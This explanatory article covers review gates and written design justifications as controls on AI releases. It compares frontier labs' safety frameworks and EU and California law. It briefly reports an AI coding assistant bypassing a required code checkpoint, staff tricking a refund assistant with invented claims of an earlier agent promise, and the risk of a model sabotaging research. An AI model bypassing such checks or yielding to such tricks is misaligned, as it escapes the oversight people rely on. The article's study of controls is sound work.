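# Review gates before release and written design justifications as controls over AI systems

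## What a review gate and a design justification are

A review gate is a point that a system may not pass until a named person or body has examined evidence and given approval. A design justification is a written record of one key design decision: what the designers chose, what they rejected, why, what they assumed and what evidence they had. Engineers, product managers and regulators used both long before anyone applied them to AI. Companies that build or use AI systems now rely on them to decide whether a system is ready for release and how much it may do without a person's approval.

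In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-service assistant on a language model, an AI program that reads and writes text. The assistant has only answered questions so far, but the shop now wants to let it issue refunds of up to 200 dollars without a human involved. This power is modest, but the assistant would be spending the shop's money, and strangers would be trying all day to persuade it to give them refunds.

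### The parts of a review gate

A planned step, such as a launch, usually triggers a review gate, but a measurement that crosses a threshold can also trigger one. The shop has a standing rule that no AI system may spend money before a review, so the refund plan triggers the gate as soon as the team proposes it.

The team then submits evidence, and it helps to know beforehand what to bring. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* describes gates for new commercial products where the business specifies these "deliverables" in advance. The refund team brings test results, a cost estimate and its design justification.

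A reviewer examines the evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997), which explains the agency's rules on device design, calls for at least one reviewer with no direct responsibility for the work under review, since people close to a design may overlook its errors. Reviewers also need relevant experience. In one case from the guidance, a small manufacturer showed a new design to several surgeons, who thought it was terrific. Two operating-room nurses then joined the final review. Nurses were the main users of the device, but nobody had consulted one before, and the manufacturer changed the design as a result. The shop picks a security engineer and a fraud analyst, neither of whom built the assistant.

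Somebody also has to hold the decision right, the authority to approve, refuse or attach conditions. According to FDA, reviewers at some companies advise a manager who picks the course of action, while at others the reviewers can decide and commit resources themselves. Either arrangement is acceptable as long as the manufacturer writes down which one it uses. Otherwise reviewers may believe they are deciding while the manager believes they are commenting. At the shop, the head of payments holds the decision right, and the engineer and the analyst advise.

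The head of payments can approve, approve with conditions, ask for more evidence or refuse. Cooper's gates, which businesses use to decide where to invest, have nearly the same outcomes: Go, Kill, Hold or Recycle. A false approval lets an unsafe system through, which here would cost the shop whatever it pays out to fraudsters. A false refusal stops a safe system, so honest customers would keep waiting days for refunds that a machine could have handled in a minute, and probably nobody would count that loss.

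An approval also needs a re-review trigger, an event or date set in advance that reopens the approval. Without one, the approval tends to become permanent.

### The parts of a design justification

The refund team writes its justification in a few lines:

- Decision: the assistant may refund up to $200 per order without human approval.
- Alternatives rejected: a person approves every refund (customers wait two days); a limit of $50 (covers fewer than half of requests).
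- Reasons: staff time costs $6 per request. The assistant wrongly pays about 1 request in 100, and the average wrong payment is $60, so its errors cost about $0.60 per request.
- Assumptions: the shop keeps the model it tested; customers behave as they did with human staff.
- Evidence: a replay of 2,000 past requests, in which the assistant made 20 wrong refunds.
- Re-review trigger: a new model, a new limit, an error rate above 2% in the weekly sample, or six months.

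Someone who sees only "limit: $200" in a settings file cannot tell whether the number came from analysis or from habit. In *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), an article on the site of the software consultancy Cognitect, the programmer Michael Nygard wrote that a newcomer who doesn't know the reasons for an old decision can only accept or change it blindly, so either choice turns out well only by luck.

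Most of the risk is in the assumptions. The arithmetic in the refund record is sound, and the assistant looks ten times cheaper than a person. But all 2,000 test requests came from people writing to human staff, so the replay includes nobody who was trying to trick a machine.

In *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce*, Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti (2026) describe an exam-grading application that one of them built with an AI coding assistant. The code relied on an unwritten assumption about how to identify exam questions. As the requirements grew, the assumption stopped holding, and edits to one exam began to show up in another while several hundred automated tests still passed. The team later began recording assumptions, each with an explicit trigger for revisiting it, and at least one came up for review as intended when a later change put it in doubt. This is one project with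 one developer, so it illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often it works.

### What each needs from the other

At the gate, the fraud analyst does not believe the claim that customers will behave as they did with human staff, and the head of payments asks for more evidence. Staff spend a week trying to talk the assistant into refunds it should not give. Of their 200 attempts, 30 succeed, mostly through a made-up story about an earlier promise from a human agent. The head of payments then approves the release with two conditions: one automatic refund per customer per month, and none once the day's total reaches 5,000 dollars. The team builds both limits and adds them to the record. The tricks will still work sometimes, but the daily limit caps the shop's losses from them.

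Without the record, the analyst would have seen a good demonstration and a one per cent error rate, with no stated assumption to challenge. The team could also have ignored the analyst's objection and launched anyway if there had been no gate. The two controls work together because the record states claims that a reviewer can test, and the gate lets that reviewer stop the launch. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a study of what decision records must contain, quotes the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which has the same two parts: an actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and a forum can ask questions and pass judgement, with possible consequences for the actor.

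Simple software cannot replace that reader. Brandes made 164 variants of three synthetic decision records, each with one defect, and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted the rest. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were empty. These results concern one format and defects that Brandes introduced, and a stricter check would catch the blanks. However, a false record passes even the stricter checks that Brandes proposes. If the refund team had falsely written "200 attempts, none successful", only a person who asked to see the attempts would have discovered the error.

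### Where the two practices come from

Written design justifications go back at least to 1970, when Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems for planning and policy debates. According to Brandes, people using such a system write down the issues, the positions on each, and the arguments for and against those positions. Software architects, who decide the overall structure of programs, later developed their own forms. In 2005, Tyree and Akerman published a template with places for rationale, assumptions and consequences, according to *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026).

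Nygard's 2011 "architecture decision record" is much leaner. It covers the title, context, decision, status and consequences in one or two pages. Teams keep reversed decisions on file and mark them as superseded. Nygard kept the form short because, in his experience, nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date. But it has no separate section for rejected alternatives, assumptions or a re-review trigger. Brandes points out that it also has no section for the authority that made the decision.

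*One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) compared five templates and then tried the best two on 33 software engineering students. Nygard's short form scored higher overall than a fuller one called MADR. The score combined how easily students could identify the main fields, how quickly and easily they could write a record, and whether they would recommend the template. The experiment did not test whether a record helped a later reader notice that an assumption had failed, which is what matters for a gate. The result is a reason to keep forms short, but it does not show whether a short form is enough for control.

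Review gates come from product development and from regulation. The management scholar Robert Cooper coined the term "Stage-Gate", which first appeared in print in 1988, and his *Stage-gate systems* (1990) presented the method as a new tool for managing new products. To protect the company's investment, senior managers ask at each gate whether a project deserves its next round of money and people. Design reviews for medical devices, which are meant to protect patients, had already combined the gate and the written record in one procedure by 1997. Under FDA guidance from that year, manufacturers hold reviews at suitable stages of development and enter the results, the date and the reviewers' names in a "design history file". The agency has since revised the underlying regulation.

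In AI, written records came before review gates. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with each trained model. A model card has nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data, test results broken down by group, and ethical considerations. The sections all describe the model and don't cover why the developer decided to release it or what else the developer considered.

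In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed that a company's own auditors examine an AI system during development and before launch. They also borrowed the design history file from medical devices so that people could later reconstruct the key decisions. In one of their two hypothetical cases, a photo-booth company's smile detector gets conditional approval, subject to changes such as more varied training data and a privacy notice. In the other, a tool for screening families for child abuse might be stalled or cancelled. In the terms above, the auditors advise and the company's leadership holds the decision right. Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and they treat internal audit as only one of several checks.

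Developers of the most capable models have since added their own terms. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Reaching one can trigger a review gate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is roughly a design justification for a whole system rather than for one decision. A system card, also called a model card, especially for smaller models, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and reasons for release. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release, so a gate that applies only to public release does not cover it.

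### Passive and outdated controls

A passive control is a gate or record that still exists but can no longer change what anyone builds or releases.

Suppose the shop had announced automatic refunds for 1 March, bought the advertising and moved its refund staff to other work before holding the review on 26 February. The fraud analyst raises the same objection, but the test would take a week and the shop has three days. Refusing would now mean cancelling the campaign and calling back the staff, so the head of payments, who still formally holds the decision right, approves the release. The minutes might look the same as those of a real review.

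Cooper describes the same problem in product development. Projects gain momentum from company politics, executive pressure and money already spent. In many firms, according to Cooper, managers never intended to cancel a project after the first approval, so later gates become progress meetings. Cooper doesn't count such firms and sells the method meant to fix the problem, but the mechanism is plausible. FDA's guidance describes the same pressure in engineering, where corrections become more expensive and there is less room for good ones as a design nears completion.

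A gate can also be passive because nothing enforces it. On the grading project, Weber and colleagues introduced a rule that every code change had to pass a checkpoint before it joined the main program. The AI coding assistant bypassed it that same day, and only 5 of 39 code changes had the written specification the process required. The developer then blocked the assistant from writing directly to the main program, and 22 of the next 27 changes had a specification. The team calls this before-and-after comparison anecdotal.

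Records also become passive, typically when a team writes the justification after building the system. Brandes notes that such a record may well be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation.

An outdated control is an approval or record whose assumptions no longer match the system, its use or current knowledge. In the version of the refund example where the review went well, the sales team raises the limit to 1,000 dollars for the holidays four months later and lifts the daily cap to match, and engineers replace the model with a newer one. The record still describes a 200-dollar limit and the old model. If the new model wrongly pays 3 requests in 100 and the average wrong payment is now 300 dollars, errors cost 9 dollars per request, more than the 6 dollars of staff time the assistant was meant to save.

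Both changes were on the list of re-review triggers, but nobody checked it because the list was in a document and the limit was on a settings page. This is a common weakness of decision records. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for storing such knowledge in the code's change history, observes that people have to update separate files by hand and that these routinely go stale.

Both of the shop's changes were material changes. A change to the system, its use or the evidence about it is material if it undermines a reason for the approval. Changing the colour of the chat window would not be material. A material change can occur even if the shop changes nothing, such as when someone posts online a sentence that reliably gets a refund out of the assistant. That post is new evidence, and it undermines a reason for the approval.

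The two failures need different repairs. A passive gate fails on the day of the review, and a better record will not fix it; the shop has to hold the review before it commits to a date. An outdated approval may have come from an excellent review, but it lacks a trigger that somebody is obliged to act on, such as a settings page that blocks any limit above 200 dollars until the head of payments has signed again. Adding two more reviewers to the launch meeting would not address the shop's holiday losses, because the launch review had worked.

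## What AI companies' own rules require before a release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written and published rules for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release. They can and do change these rules. The rules deal mainly with catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, counts harm as severe only if it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Any harm the shop's refund assistant could do would fall far below that threshold.

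### How a model gets through OpenAI's process

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient.

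OpenAI begins with automated tests. Before running them, it sets the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the best supporting software available, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The group also weighs how good the tests were, so a score alone doesn't determine its finding. Reviewers can therefore catch a danger that a poor test missed, but they can also dismiss an inconvenient result by faulting the test.

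If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, the closest thing in the process to a design justification. They list the plausible routes to severe harm and match each one to safeguards. For each safeguard, they choose a way to measure how well it works and a level it must reach. For example, a malicious user might trick the model into helping with a weapon. The safeguards could be training the model to refuse and running a second model to detect suspicious requests. OpenAI could test them by having experts try to get past the refusals, recording how much effort it takes, and checking what share of the attempts the second model detects. In the report, staff also estimate the remaining risk and note any limitations in the evidence.

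The framework doesn't specify how small the remaining risk must be. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" it, and the group judges what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, finds the new structure more sensible than the old one but objects that the safeguards sections set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right, because a reader can tell from the framework which reports OpenAI must produce but not what result would stop a launch.

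After reading the Safeguards Report, the advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. None of these options is equivalent to Cooper's "Kill". OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Under Appendix B of the framework, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group's participation. In OpenAI's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms that leadership can renew.

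The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can review its decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse those decisions. But the appendix doesn't require leadership to tell the committee before a launch, so the board might reverse a decision only after the model is out. That would still help if the model runs on OpenAI's own servers, because the company can switch it off. It would do little if OpenAI had released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because other people would already have copies.

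The appendix also has a fast track for emergencies, not for speeding up product releases. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the group to process a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership.

OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. For major deployments, OpenAI publishes the scope of testing, the results in each category and the reasons for the deployment decision, with redactions where it thinks necessary. This list does not include the group's recommendation, so outsiders might never know if leadership had overruled its advisers, though an employee could find out.

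### What reopens an approval at OpenAI

The framework applies again when a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Examples include releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). Requiring another review after such a change is sensible, but it depends on someone at OpenAI recognizing that the old reports no longer apply.

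OpenAI may derive a new model from an approved one by fine-tuning it, distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it) or quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely to save memory). If the original model was below High, the new one ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. This saves a lot of repeated work, but the framework is also meant to catch derived models with "unexpectedly significant" gains, and an unexpected gain is hard to find without testing for it.

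An approval can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. OpenAI treats any one-time capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. A finding that a model is below High therefore depends partly on a guess about what users will discover later. OpenAI says it monitors new techniques and reassesses its tests "as needed", but it gives no date. It also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

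OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that explains how the company meets its legal duties, is stricter on this point. Under it, OpenAI writes down why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the safety report for each of its most capable models. It can skip an update if, for example, the model's capabilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

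The Preparedness Framework may be out of date. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it wrote version 2 partly because it could now improve models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. It also wanted a clearer account of how it designs and checks safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model called Astra. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On the same day, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a new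 framework was on the way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the model as Critical, and its link to the framework still led to the announcement of version 2.

### Anthropic reviews its risks on a schedule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centers on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than for each release. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. In it, the company assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Version 3.4 of the policy has been in force since July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

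Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree. They send the approved report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors.

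Scheduled reports don't cover models that come out between them. Anthropic partly fills this gap by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. In the next Risk Report, it must also review whether its decisions to use such models internally still appear reasonable in light of new information. Few rules require a company to re-examine its old approvals in this way, though by then the model may have been in use for months.

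Anthropic's rules require outside review only if a model could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and Anthropic has cut so much from the public report that readers could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier but has not yet committed to doing so.

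In its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Its stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while the rest carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

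This change reduces the pressure on a company to develop safeguards, because its rule now gives way when competitors ignore it. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the original idea in 2023, one goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards by ruling out certain models until the safeguards existed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research group on AI policy, still prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It also warns that the Risk Reports rely largely on self-reporting and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

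Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has a highly capable model, clearly leads its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It would also "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models.

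Anthropic also publishes a change log, which serves as a set of short design justifications for the policy. In 2024, for example, the company moved from testing every three months to every six because the shorter interval left teams too little time to improve the tests. In July 2026 it promised the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees rather than all regular staff, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

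### Google DeepMind asks whether a change undermines the old reasons

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest test for a material change. The company assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment. A later version needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company believes this could undermine its original justification for accepting the risk. Staff check new versions for such changes after a round of further training.

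The test covers changes in the model, not in the world around it. If someone finds a new way past the safeguards, the company learns of it through monitoring after release. The company may then update its safety case, and any material update goes back for review.

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets "alert thresholds" a little below them so that a model does not reach a critical level unnoticed between assessments. When a model reaches a critical level, the company adds a safety case to its assessment of the remaining risk. It can then deploy the model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds that risk acceptable.

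The framework does not identify this function. Google DeepMind added a one-paragraph section on governance in version 3.1, in April 2026, but it names no committee or officer. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers the update an improvement overall but calls this section thin and finds little external accountability. Without knowing who makes the decision, an outsider cannot assess whether the decision-maker is independent of the team that built the model.

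Google DeepMind gives fewer reasons for its revisions than Anthropic does. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented version 3 as a way to cover more kinds of risk and refine the assessment process as models become more powerful. Version 3.1, the newest listed on the company's *Frontier safety* page, added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. It also raised security standards to guard against insiders and attackers without state backing. The change log mostly lists the changes rather than the reasons for them.

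### The three procedures compared

The table gives the duties and powers in the companies' main policies, leaving out what the law adds.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold existing safeguards don't address | A date every 3–6 months; a significantly more capable or riskier model in between | First external deployment of a new frontier model; later versions with material capability gains |
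| Who writes | Staff, team not named | Internal experts | Not named |
| Who reviews | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues, usually trusted outsiders; formal external review in some cases | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same unnamed function |
| Who can overrule | Leadership can overrule the advisers; the board can reverse leadership | No general power stated; board and Trust must approve in one special case | Not stated |
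| What the company publishes | Test results and reasons for major deployments, with redactions | Risk Reports with redactions; some analyses of single models | No duty to publish assessments; aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks |
| What reopens approval | Changed deployment, unexpected capability gains, evidence that safeguards are failing | The next report, or a significantly riskier model | Capability gains that undermine the justification; material updates to a safety case |
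| Internal deployment | Partly: major new agents, large-scale use at High cyber capability, all development at Critical | Partly: riskier models, often after use has begun | Partly: high-risk uses of models that reach research or misalignment thresholds |

All three companies' rules only partly cover internal deployment, even though a model can do harm before any customer uses it, for instance by sabotaging the research it is helping with. Google DeepMind requires approval before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, once a model reaches the relevant threshold. It exempts internal use from the deployment safeguards for weapons and cyberattacks because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient. Anthropic's policy sets a deadline for analysing a riskier internal model but describes no separate review gate before the model is used, although Anthropic's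 *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review process before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alignment tests and close monitoring among the company's controls on internal use.

The companies also treat competitors' releases differently. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve a Risk Report if reasoning about competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Google DeepMind lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models as one of several factors in judging misuse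 risk, and requires no extra step.

Anthropic's rule looks like the best of the three because it requires someone else's consent when the company argues that its competitors are worse. A company under commercial pressure will find that argument easy to believe. OpenAI's conditions are stricter in substance, but the people who decide whether the company has met them could be the same people who want to launch.

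### Should leadership be able to overrule its advisers?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, criticises OpenAI in its Summer 2026 index because the company's leadership can overrule its safety advisers. Appendix B gives leadership this power. The worry is that a delay immediately confronts a chief executive with lost sales and impatient investors, while the harm from a false approval may come much later and fall on other people. Leadership also picks the advisers, so an adviser who objects too often may not get another term.

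There is still a good case for letting executives decide. Someone has to weigh the risks against benefits outside the advisers' expertise, including those lost by refusing a safe and useful model. If a named executive decides, the board knows whom to hold responsible, whereas committee members can blame one another. A committee with a veto could also block a launch by never reaching a conclusion. Advisers may also write more bluntly if raising a concern does not automatically cancel a product. The FDA accepts either arrangement for medical devices.

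Executives also make the release decision at Anthropic, and Google DeepMind does not disclose who makes it, so the criticism doesn't really set OpenAI apart. OpenAI is at least open about the arrangement. A better remedy than taking the decision away from the chief executive would probably be to require more disclosure. OpenAI could keep Appendix B almost as it is and add a duty to tell the board committee, before launch, whenever leadership departs from the group's advice, and to publish the reasons afterwards.

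The framework does not show how often leadership overrules the group, or whether the group has learned to recommend whatever leadership wants. A policy is good evidence of who has which duties and powers, and of what is missing, such as a named decision-maker at Google DeepMind. It is poor evidence of what people say in the review, or of who is still there to take part. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The text of version 2 is consistent with either account.

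Anthropic's policy allows some outside checking. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The reviewer could discover that the company had skipped a required approval, but would not assess whether an approval was wise, because the review covers procedure and not outcomes.

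## What laws require and who may stop a release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their own release rules and can rewrite them. The European Union and California have since passed laws that impose duties the companies cannot drop on their own. Most of these duties require companies to write down their reasons and disclose them. Very few provisions let anyone outside the company block a release.

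A duty to document requires a company to record its reasons and keep the record. A duty to submit requires it to send the record to someone, usually a regulator. A power to block lets someone outside the company refuse a release, or order the product off the market afterwards. If the law required the online shop only to document its refund assistant, the fraud analyst's objection could sit unread in a folder. If the shop also had to submit the record, an official might read the objection, but would need a power to block to keep the assistant off the website.

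### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including hiring, policing and biometric identification. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws regulate, such as a medical device. Handling refunds is not on the list, so these requirements would not apply to the shop's assistant.

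Under Annex IV of the EU AI Act, a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants must describe the tool's "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". If it trained the tool on managers' past hiring decisions, for example, it would have to explain why and state any assumption that those decisions were good ones. It must also record trade-offs, keep test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and describe later changes to the tool. This comes close to a full design justification, but Annex IV doesn't require the company to say which alternatives it rejected, or what event or date should reopen the decision.

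The company then checks its own compliance. Under Article 43, no outside body takes part in the assessment for any use in Annex III except biometrics. The person who decides whether the hiring tool is ready for sale therefore works for the company that sells it. National regulators can ask to see the file and order the tool off the market later, but they do not approve it beforehand.

If official technical standards don't exist, or the company has not fully applied them, a notified body must assess a biometric system before release. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check products, and it can withhold the certificate that the company needs. But the company may choose any notified body, so one with a reputation for refusing could lose business. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own law, which may also require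 assessment by an outside body.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for assessing some high-risk systems before they go on sale. This covers most systems that need an outside assessment and are either built on the company's own general-purpose model or part of a very large online platform. The Commission assigns a notified body to do the assessment on its behalf. The company still pays for the assessment but no longer chooses the notified body. This gives a public authority the power to block a release, but only for a few systems, because most Annex III uses need no outside assessment.

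A system must be assessed again after a "substantial modification". According to Recital 128, this covers changes that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, and any change in the system's intended purpose. If the company adapted its hiring tool to choose which employees to dismiss, it would have to repeat its self-assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not require a new one.

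Only a change to the system or its purpose triggers this re-review. If researchers discovered that the unchanged hiring tool marks down applicants over fifty, the discovery alone would not trigger it. The company would have to catch the problem through its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, which Annex IV also requires.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union said it made the change because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

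A system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The company could keep selling its 2027 hiring tool for years without an Annex IV file if it made no significant design changes, so the exemption gives companies a reason not to improve old systems. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

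### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, can follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They may instead show in another way that they comply with the Act, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

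A company that signs the Code first writes a framework that divides each main risk into tiers and justifies the company's criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies must decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, rather than around launch. This matters because a company finds it much easier to be strict about a model it hasn't built yet. The framework must also describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead, and by what process, though a company may answer that they don't.

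Before putting a model on the market, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It then sends the AI Office a model report that justifies accepting the remaining risk.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that tests AI models, shows how a company might do this. Under the template, the company repeats the full assessment after a material change in the model's capabilities, in what people can do with it, or in the assumptions behind accepting its risks, and at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the six-monthly assessment if the model has not changed since the last report, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". OpenAI's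 six-month rule has much the same exceptions.

A trigger that combines events with a date is better than either alone, because people are less likely to overlook a date than an event. But the six-month schedule covers only a company's most capable models. An older model leaves the schedule when its successor arrives, even if millions of people still use it. After that, the trigger depends on someone noticing a material change.

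Under the Code, the company also reviews the framework itself at least every 12 months, or sooner if something such as a serious incident casts doubt on it. Each new version comes with a change log explaining how and why the company changed the framework, and the AI Office gets access to the unredacted text within five business days.

The AI Office receives the company's reasons for a release, but the company does not need its approval to launch. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall would do little once a model's weights are public.

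### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The law covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A model trained with less computation is not covered, however capable it is. Most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

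Each of these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The law covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's framework does. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. In effect, the law requires a review gate but lets the developer design it.

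The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report, which can be a system card, summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. But the developer may publish it at the same time as the model, which gives outside readers no chance to object before release. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a model is "substantially modified", so it largely controls when this duty applies.

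The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification".

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to a million dollars per violation. This improves on a voluntary policy because the framework is legally binding while it is in force. But the company can still change it. The text appears to let a company loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. The maximum fine per violation is also small, at less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

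SB 53 also covers internal deployment. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office keeps the summaries confidential, and the law gives it no power to halt the internal use.

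California's SB 53 gives nobody outside the company the power to refuse a release. The state's Attorney General can sue for fines but cannot use the law to recall a model.

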